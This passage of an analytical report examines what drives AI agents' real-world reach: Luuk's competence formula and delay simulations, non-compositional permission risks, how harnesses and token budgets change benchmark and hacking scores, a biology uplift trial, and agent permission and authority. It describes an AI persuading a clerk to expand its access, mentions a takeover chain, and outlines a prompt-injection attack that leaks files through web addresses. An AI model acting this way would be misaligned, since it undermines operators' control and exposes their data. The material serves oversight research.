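where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each scored from 0 to 1. The first term represents what an agent achieves by discovering something new, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it achieves through control alone. He calls this the "competence circuit".

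Luuk defines intelligence as efficiency in choosing hypotheses that turn out to be correct. To compare two systems, a tester gives them the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, asks each for a ranked list of proposals, and checks every proposal. Higher-ranked proposals carry more weight. Suppose two invoice systems each list three ledger entries that might be wrong, weighted 3, 2 and 1. A system that is right about its first and third entries scores 4 out of 6, while one that is right only about its second scores 2. The system with the higher average over many such tasks is more intelligent in that field. This test ranks systems but does not show which of them has an intelligence of 0.5. Luuk says only that 1 is the level beyond which further intelligence makes no material difference.

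Knowledge consists of the relevant facts a system can read with its initial access, without running experiments or breaking into anything. It overlaps with capability and resources because it includes what the model learned in training and the documents it can consult. A score of 1 means the system knows enough to make full use of the control it has.

Luuk defines control as the set of actions that an agent can carry out under its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. This single variable covers interfaces, technical permission, delegated authority and institutional permission. He counts an action only if it is both permitted and executable, so it is unclear how to classify the cancellation of the gym booking in Melbourne, which the software allowed but the assistant had no right to make. He also gives no rule for turning a set of actions into a number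 between 0 and 1.

The formula rests on four axioms:

1. Intelligence has an impact only to the extent that the agent has relevant knowledge.
2. Knowledge has a negligible impact if the agent cannot act or communicate.
3. Control can have a large impact even without much understanding.
4. Known procedures can substitute for intelligence.

The first two axioms require the intelligence term to be zero when either knowledge or control is missing, and the product IKC does this. The other two justify adding KC and C. Luuk acknowledges that other increasing functions with the same zeros would work equally well, and calls the product the minimal choice. He describes the sum as an accounting device for comparing ways to limit an agent, "not meant as a calibrated quantitative law."

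Suppose the invoice system has I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2. Its three terms are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so its competence is 0.35. Doubling its intelligence raises its competence to 0.40, doubling its knowledge raises it to 0.50, and doubling its control raises it to 0.70.

### How much of the ranking comes from the formula

These results look like evidence that control matters more than intelligence, but the formula partly guarantees them. It factors into

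C(1 + K + IK)

so the total is proportional to control, and doubling C always doubles the result. The expression in brackets can only vary between 1 and 3. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 changes it from 1 + K to 1 + 2K, which multiplies the total by at most 1.5, and only when K is 1. A system with no intelligence or knowledge at all and a control score of 0.31 therefore outranks a system with perfect intelligence and knowledge and a control score of 0.10, by 0.31 to 0.30.

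The four axioms do not imply these proportions. The formula 10IKC + KC + C also satisfies the axioms, but with it, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 can multiply the total by 6. The limit of 1.5 comes from giving the three terms equal weight, which Luuk does not support with evidence. Making the total proportional to control is also a choice. If the formula used the square root of C instead, doubling control would increase the total by only 41 per cent.

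Luuk supports the axioms with two historical arguments. The first is that Archimedes, though probably as brilliant as Einstein, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. The example is good evidence that some discoveries require earlier knowledge, which is close to the first axiom. But Archimedes also added to human knowledge through his own intelligence, and the formula leaves this out because it treats knowledge as a fixed input.

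His second argument is that leaders of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state can cause enormous harm because they control its budgets, personnel and coercive institutions. Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme discussed earlier, supports the same axiom, since a crude calculation did great damage once the state enforced it. However, autocrats also command officials who know how to collect taxes and run railways, so their careers do not show what control achieves without other people's intelligence and knowledge. Neither historical argument compares the effect of a given increase in intelligence with that of a given increase in control, which a ranking requires.

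Luuk's way of counting also favours control, because it records access gained by hacking into a database or tricking someone as an increase in control. Suppose the invoice system's intelligence rises from 0.5 to 1, and it uses its new skill to persuade a clerk to double its access. Its total rises from 0.35 to 0.80. With control unchanged, the rise in intelligence would have added only 0.05, but without that rise the system would not have gained the extra control. Luuk deals with such changes over time separately, in a six-step chain of conditions for a rapid takeover by a superintelligent system. The formula describes an agent at one moment, so it can show which source limits the agent now but not which one the agent could use to gain the others.

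The formula is more convincing as a qualitative argument about safeguards. Under Luuk's axioms, limiting control reduces the impact of everything else, whereas limiting intelligence does not affect known procedures or direct control. If a company replaces its invoice model with a less intelligent one, the system can still empty the account by following a simple script.

### How much faster a more intelligent agent can be

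Luuk also derives a bound on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. He imagines an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and has a chance r of success. The overall chance that a pick is productive is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

An agent needs 1/π tests on average to reach its next productive hypothesis. To find how many times faster the more intelligent of two agents is, one divides its π by the other's:

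M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

Suppose β is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. Their chances of a productive pick are 0.91 and 0.19, so they need about 1.1 and 5.3 tests, and the first agent is 4.8 times faster. If half the pool is productive, the advantage falls to 1.7, because random guessing works fairly well. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the advantage rises to 8.3. As r, the productive share of the pool, approaches zero, the advantage approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

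In this model, intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, and the ceiling depends only on the two values of β. The ceiling can be high. For example, it is 1,000 if the weaker agent has a β of 0.0009. Luuk does not report a measured β for human scientists or for any existing AI model, so a regulator cannot yet use the bound to estimate how large a real system's advantage might be.

The model also assumes that intelligence affects only the choice among hypotheses already in the pool. Both agents face the same pool and take the same time over each test. A chemist might think of a hypothesis that nobody had listed, or devise one experiment that settles ten questions. Luuk describes the fixed testing time as his model's strongest structural commitment. He replies that developing and validating a new experimental method also takes time, but concedes that better instruments could make later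 tests much faster, a possibility his model leaves out.

### What the simulation found

Luuk then simulated agents searching an "NK fitness landscape", a standard artificial problem in which the value of each choice depends on some of the others. The landscape has 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others. In five of the six scenarios, Luuk added useless hypotheses that waste the agent's time. He ran each scenario 100 times with agents at five levels of intelligence and measured how long they took to find all the improvements available to them.

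The table compares Luuk's "regular" agent (β = 0.1) with his "superintelligent" agent (β = 0.9). Times are averages in arbitrary units.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% known, nine useless for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
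| Digital, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: as digital, but each test takes 100 times as long and choices interact more | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The delays represent institutional checks such as a second person's approval. Luuk placed them on ten hypotheses that many others depend on. Testing one of these takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital scenario and 5 times in the physical one. In the digital scenario, the delays reduce the advantage of superintelligence from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that such checks slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, because these agents waste little time on anything else. The agents also tend to leave the slow steps until last and then have to wait for them.

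That conclusion holds for proportions but not for absolute times. The delays make the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. But they add about 56 units to the regular agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's, so the superintelligent agent's lead grows from 80 units to 95. Adding 41 units to both original times would reduce the ratio between them to about 2.5, so the ratio falls mostly because similar delays are added to a short time and a long one. For someone trying to stop a dangerous system, the more useful result may be that the superintelligent agent takes 51.5 units instead of 10.5, which leaves about five times as long to notice it.

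In Luuk's simulation, limiting intelligence slows the agent more than restricting control does. Reducing intelligence (β) from 0.9 to 0.1 slows the agent to 90.3 units in the digital scenario, compared with 51.5 for the delays that restrict control. The difference is larger in the physical scenario, at 8,753 units against 1,846. But Luuk could have chosen longer delays or a smaller gap in intelligence, so the simulation doesn't show which method works better.

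Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, and defends his priority on practical grounds. He argues that operators cannot reduce a system's intelligence fast enough if it is improving itself rapidly, and that if it is improving slowly, limits on control and knowledge will also have time to work. Less intelligent models are also less useful, so developers have little incentive to build them. These arguments about what regulators can achieve are reasonable, but they do not depend on the simulation.

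The simulation also does not test the competence circuit directly. It measures the time agents need to make discoveries and never calculates IKC + KC + C. It represents restrictions on control only as delays that always end, whereas a bank can refuse a payment. The comparison with the mathematical bound is also loose. Luuk estimates that about 5 per cent of tests succeed in the noisiest scenarios, which would give an advantage of 6.2 under his equation, but the digital agents reached 8.6. The equation assumes a fixed pool, but the simulated pool changes with every test. Luuk says that the simulation "is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems", and he asks other researchers to check the bound and the effect of delays on real agents.

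### Harmless permissions that become harmful together

The competence circuit gives control a single score, but the importance of one more permission depends on which permissions a system already has. Suppose one AI agent at the company can edit suppliers' bank details, and another can release payments to whatever account is on file. The first cannot move money, and the second can pay only the accounts that the finance team has recorded. An agent with both permissions, or the two agents working together, could enter a new account number and send money to it.

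*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) puts the problem in mathematical form. Spera uses "capability" broadly, for models, tools, software services and even processes that people assist with. He starts with a set of capabilities and rules for which capabilities together make another available. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the "closure" of the set, which contains everything that someone with those capabilities could reach. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

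The smallest counterexample has three items: editing bank details (u₁), releasing payments (u₂) and diverting money (f), which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. A set containing only u₁ or only u₂ is therefore safe, but combining the two sets gives an unsafe one. A company that checks each component separately has no guarantee that the whole is safe.

A diagram with arrows from one capability to another cannot represent this rule directly. An arrow from u₁ to f would mean that editing bank details is enough to divert money, but leaving it out would hide the danger. Spera notes that one could add an artificial node for "both u₁ and u₂". However, whoever draws the diagram must already know that the combination matters.

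Adding up risk scores does not always separate dangerous combinations of permissions from harmless ones. It can work with two permissions. If editing bank details and releasing payments could together enable fraud, a company could give each permission 6 points and investigate any system whose total exceeds 10. Now suppose there are two more permissions, reading salary records and sending email outside the company, which together could cause a leak. Assume that all other pairs are harmless. For both dangerous pairs to exceed 10 points, the four scores must add up to more than 20. But the same four permissions also form two harmless pairs, editing bank details with reading salaries and releasing payments with sending email, so at least one of those pairs must also exceed 10. Whatever scores the company chooses, it will either miss a dangerous pair or investigate a harmless one.

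Spera claims to have formalised the underlying phenomenon for AI agents, not to have discovered it. He says logicians already knew of it and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also argue that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely in a group.

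Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that about 43 per cent contained at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities jointly. Most such dependencies are presumably harmless. In Spera's example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The figure suggests that joint dependencies are common, but it is not evidence that dangerous ones are common. In one benchmark, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and the same team processed both datasets. Spera says a replication on two further benchmarks is still pending. He works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his methods, so he has a commercial interest in the approach.

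A company with a complete list of rules can check a particular set of permissions quickly, because the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the list. Finding every dangerous combination in advance is much harder. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million sets of all sizes. In practice, writing the rules is probably harder still, since a fraudster looks for combinations that nobody has listed. Spera's rules also only add capabilities, so in his model removing something from a safe set always leaves it safe, but in a real company removing the fraud check could make a safe system dangerous.

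Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, tries to build combinations into the score. He is particularly concerned with gatekeeper agents. An agent that cannot read payroll data might still approve another agent's request to read it, and a reviewer who checks the first agent's permissions one by one may overlook that influence. Parisel therefore scores pairs of actions by how far apart their resources are in the organisation's hierarchy, and multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Two resources in different departments have a distance of 1/2 and two in the same department have a distance of 1/8, so at the highest sensitivity the scores are 1 and 1/4.

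These scores matter only when two agents can influence each other, either by communicating or because one can write to something the other reads. The company then compares the largest relevant score for that pair with its chosen threshold. If an invoice agent can message a human resources agent, the pair's score might exceed the threshold even if neither agent has unusual permissions.

This method catches connections between departments that a review of single permissions would miss. However, two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, even if one creates a payment and the other approves it. Parisel covers such differences in a separate part of his analysis. The sensitivity multipliers and the threshold are policy choices. He presents the result as a measure of risk in how a company has configured its agents, not as evidence that one agent has influenced another.

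## What do data, computing power and money add?

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they normally stay the same while people use it. The model's results can still change a great deal with the resources its operator supplies. The ledger gives the invoice system facts that were not in its training data. With more computing power, the system can recheck a doubtful bill, or the company can run forty copies on the last day of the month. Memory lets the system resume Friday's dispute with a supplier on Monday, and money pays for a credit report or an hour of an accountant's time.

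The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the model the same and change only its resources. Most of the experiments described here concern computing power and memory, and far fewer concern data or money spent on anything other than computing.

### Data and memory

Retrieved data matter most when an answer depends on a fact the model cannot have learned, such as whether a supplier already billed for the same goods in March. They may add little if the model already knows what the documents contain, or if finding the fact is not the hard part. For a test on unsolved mathematical problems, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. They report that the library had made no difference to accuracy on a related set of problems, but they included it in case later models could use it better. That result is little evidence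 about the value of private records such as the supplier's bills.

Memory made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Models score higher when they need fewer actions compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, runs every model through the same "harness", the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game.

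After its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly, OpenAI examined this harness and reported its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote roughly a sixth as much text as before.

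OpenAI ran that test itself and used it to recommend its own software, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

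| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

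The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness provides all the information a player needs to solve each game, so the gain probably comes from what the model can carry from one move to the next. Better memory also reduced the need for computing power. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the model used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter.

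Confusing the two harnesses exaggerates how much the model itself improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still large, but about 37 of the 92 percentage points in the reported comparison came from the change of harness.

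### Longer attempts

A model can use extra computing power to reason for longer, try more steps and recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the AI security company Irregular, found that success at hacking exercises rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the token budget therefore added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 2 to 4 million tokens adds three points, the same gain later might require going from 32 to 64 million.

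For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. An attacker could easily afford a single run, but a tester pays much more because estimating a success rate takes many runs on many tasks.

AISI published further results in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures performance by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

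The increase is so large partly because longer tasks need more tokens. A low limit stops the agent on the longest tasks first, and the tester may mistake an unfinished attempt for a lack of skill. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a limit under 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra computing power than older ones do, so progress in hacking over the past year looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

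Not every task benefits this much. In AISI's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual published level, and compares one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that share the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
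|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

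The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is tiny, and a far larger one still made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. Outside feedback can have a similar effect. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 points if the models were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points if they were not. An invoice system that can compare its total with the ledger should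 therefore gain more from rechecking its work than one with nothing to compare the total to.

### More attempts and more copies

An operator can also divide computing power among several copies of a model. If each copy has a chance p of solving a problem, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten copies has a 10% chance of getting the right answer, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets it is 65%. But copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, so their failures are often not independent, and the true figure may be much lower. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If ten copies calculate ten different totals for one bill, a company is no better off until it knows which total is correct.

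The last two columns of the table are relevant here, although the ten attempts were not copies working together. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so the gains depend on somebody being able to identify the successful one. Short attempts helped most on the question-and-answer benchmarks, where each attempt needs few tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

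When there are many separate tasks, running more copies of a system simply gets more of them done at once. If one copy of the invoice system processes 50 bills an hour, 40 copies can process 2,000, although no copy is more capable than before.

### What 220,000 dollars bought

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured what AI models can achieve in mathematics with a fixed sum. Its benchmark FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model must write its solution in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

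Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the benchmark's 68 problems, while four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI does not treat the 5 as a benchmark score because it attempted some problems more often than others and varied the conditions.

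The average cost per solved problem was about $10,000 in the benchmark run and at least $44,000 across all attempts. Most of the money went on failures. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, once for only $47, so repetition was unnecessary for those. Repetition helped with two others, which Astra solved in one of three attempts. Most of the rest remained unsolved after two to five attempts.

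The official score also depended on where Epoch AI set the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The attempts that ran to the limit had therefore cost $545 to $572 at Astra's real prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by discarding any solution that had cost more than $300. That removed one, a $405 disproof of what may be the oldest unsolved Erdős problem. With a limit of $450, the same run would have scored 3 out of 68. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display showed about $140 remaining when it had really spent $300, and Astra might have paced its work differently if the display had been accurate.

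Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. That total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not show what Astra could have done with more money.

Epoch AI's money bought only computing power. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also counted spending on paid services such as web searches. It calculated how each completed run would have scored under a lower spending limit, which keeps both the model and the attempt the same. Higher limits improved results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive security exercise, even when models used the paid services more. The best model on the defensive exercise used about a tenth as many tokens as some of the others.

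None of these experiments let a model hire people. If the invoice system paid an accountant $200 to settle a disputed bill, the result would depend on the accountant's skill as well as the system's, and a tester would have to decide whether to credit the system. Some tasks also require money, as in the blockchain case described earlier, where a model could not finish until it found a wallet to pay the fees.

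### Every score assumes a supply

These results show a problem with defining capability as what a system can do when it has what the task requires, because the definition does not specify how much a task requires. The same model could count as incapable of a hacking task if the task is assumed to require 2.5 million tokens, and capable if it is assumed to require 50 million. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, notes that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

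The line between capability and resources depends partly on how testers choose to measure capability. ARC Prize's standard harness leaves out the preserved reasoning that OpenAI's models have in ordinary use. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to work with that reasoning, so a test without it leaves out part of the system. Testing with or without it is reasonable, but the two methods give the same model very different scores.

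The best reply is to fix a standard supply of resources for comparisons and then report how results change as the supply grows. AISI already publishes hacking time horizons for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and Luuk's proposed test of intelligence also holds the supply fixed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Results at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could achieve, and results at the low end indicate what almost anyone could.

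This reply preserves much of the distinction. All five models on the Erdős problems had the same $300 limit, so the budget cannot explain why only Astra solved any. A curve can also show where extra resources stop helping. More tokens would probably not have improved the HealthBench scores, at least with the same set-up. But if the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

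Testers must still choose whether to match budgets in dollars or in tokens, since Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A curve also usually varies only one resource. On ARC-AGI-3, a tester who varied only the reasoning effort in the standard harness would have seen no score above 62.7% and missed the effect of memory. ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what a customer could get from Astra. Someone assessing danger should usually give more weight to the higher score, because an attacker has no reason to follow the standard conditions.

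### When more information is not enough

An AI system can itself be a resource for a person. Many models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, and governments and AI companies worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

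The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

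The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. One of these was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but that difference was also not statistically significant (P = 0.059).

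So few people finished that the main result is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they used a statistical model to combine data from all five tasks, and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

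Several things may have limited the benefit, and the trial cannot separate them. Laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, which a beginner would struggle to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have been enough.

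The trial also cannot show how much newer models would help. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and to no later OpenAI model. Newer models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and users may have become better at questioning them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to systems with extra tools, such as automated laboratory equipment. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models on these tasks.

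## What can a system reach through its technical interfaces?

A language model outputs text. To pay a bill, it needs other software to turn that text into an operation and an outside service to carry out the operation. A system's reach therefore depends on which operations the software offers and which the services accept. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024.

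### The path of one action

Suppose the invoice system has to pay a bill for $4,180. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such a request follows under MCP. The agent program, which runs the model and handles its connections, first collects a list of tools from its *tool servers*, small programs that each give access to something, such as a folder or a website. It sends the list to the model along with the bill. The model writes a structured request that specifies the tool "release payment", the amount and the account. The agent program passes this request to the right server, which contacts the bank and presents a credential, such as a secret key. The bank carries out the order and returns a result, which the agent program adds to the text the model sees. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the agent program stops it.

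The payment can fail at five points:

| Point on the path | Why the payment might stop there |
|---|---|
| Model | It queries the bill instead of requesting payment |
| Agent program | The request is malformed, or a person has to approve it first |
| Tool server | Its settings exclude payments or block the connection to the bank |
| Credential check | The key has expired, or its account has no right to pay |
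| Bank | The order exceeds a limit, or there is too little money |

A refusal by the model depends on its propensities, which a cleverly worded bill might change, but the other refusals don't depend on the model's judgement.

Leaving a tool off the model's list does not forbid the operation behind it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a design for running long-lived agents, which may write themselves new tools after deployment. Under this design, a new tool changes what an agent can request but gives it no new rights over existing resources. A request goes ahead only if it uses a recognised operation and the agent's process is active, holds a right to the resource, stays within the limits of its task, has budget left, and either satisfies a policy or gets a person's approval. The process needs a right to the resource even when a person approves the request.

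Zhang also puts the checks at the operation itself. A check inside the "release payment" tool would not stop a payment made through a second tool that reached the bank by another route. Zhang's own evaluation found no unauthorised effects in 119 checks, but the design controls only operations that pass through its software.

Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether its action succeeded, for example when the connection drops after the bank receives the order to pay the supplier. Zhang's design records the outcome as unknown and does not resend the order, because resending it might pay the supplier twice.

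At the bank's end, a component that *Practical Principles for Computer Security* calls a guard decides whether to allow a request. It establishes who is asking and looks up what that party may do. A guard cannot correct faults in what it protects. If a programming error made a bank's "check balance" operation move money, a login limited to checking balances could move money too.

The type of interface affects how easy these checks are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains that a structured request names an operation and its details, so a service can identify the caller, validate the request and record it. Some agents instead operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. The bank's website then receives a click, and a monitor has to work out from the screen that the click will pay $4,180.

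### Reading, writing and executing

Reading returns information, writing changes stored data or sends a message, and executing runs a program or command. The right to execute is usually the broadest of the three, because a command can do whatever the account running it is allowed to do. If the invoice system can run commands on the company's server, removing "delete file" from its list of tools provides little protection, since it could still delete files with a command.

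A tool meant for reading can also send information out. To fetch a web page, a system has to send the page's address, which can contain other text. Bühler and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which hidden instructions make a model include a file's contents in the address of a page it requests, so that a stranger receives them. The defence is to restrict which sites the tool can contact as well as which files it can read.

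A system with only a chat window has no tools, but it can still affect things outside the chat through whoever reads its answers, as the invoice system did in an earlier example when a clerk copied its figures. The reader can also be a program. If a script copies the system's answers into the payment queue every evening, the company has given its "text-only" system a way to write to that queue, perhaps without anyone noticing.

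### Permission and authority in computer security

Computer security distinguishes what a program may do directly from everything it can bring about. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) calls the first *permission* and the second *authority*. In its example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it even though his permissions have not changed. His authority comes from Alice's permission to read the file and talk to him, and from her habit of passing the text on.

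Permission in this sense is close to the technical permission defined earlier, but authority is very different from delegated authority, the right to decide on someone's behalf. Bob may have authority over the file without anyone having approved that authority. The term confuses programmers too. In a mailing list exchange, Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026) discussed whether "permission" and "authority" were near-synonyms. Karp answered that someone with permission to call a service has the authority to change a database if the service updates it in response.

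Suppose the invoice system can read supplier records but not change them. It can also write to a shared notes file, and every night another program copies corrected bank details from that file into the supplier records. The system has no permission to change the records, but it has the authority to do so through that program, and an auditor who looked only at the system's login would miss this.

Miller and Shapiro show that a map of permissions can rule out an effect but cannot confirm one. If no chain of permissions leads from the system to the payroll, the system cannot affect the payroll by any route the rules allow. If a chain exists, the system might be able to affect the payroll, depending on how the programs along the chain behave. An analyst can reduce this uncertainty by studying those programs, which is practical for a short script that only copies telephone numbers but much harder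 for a language model, whose behaviour varies with what it reads. An operator should usually assume that a model in the middle of a chain might pass on anything it can reach.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language. The definitions separate what a program can reach now from what it could eventually reach, similar to how Apollo's framework separates contextual from reachable capabilities.

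### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the computer architect Norm Hardy, describes how a program can misuse its permissions without malice or faulty code of its own. The example comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, saved usage statistics in a protected folder, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file where the compiler should put its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

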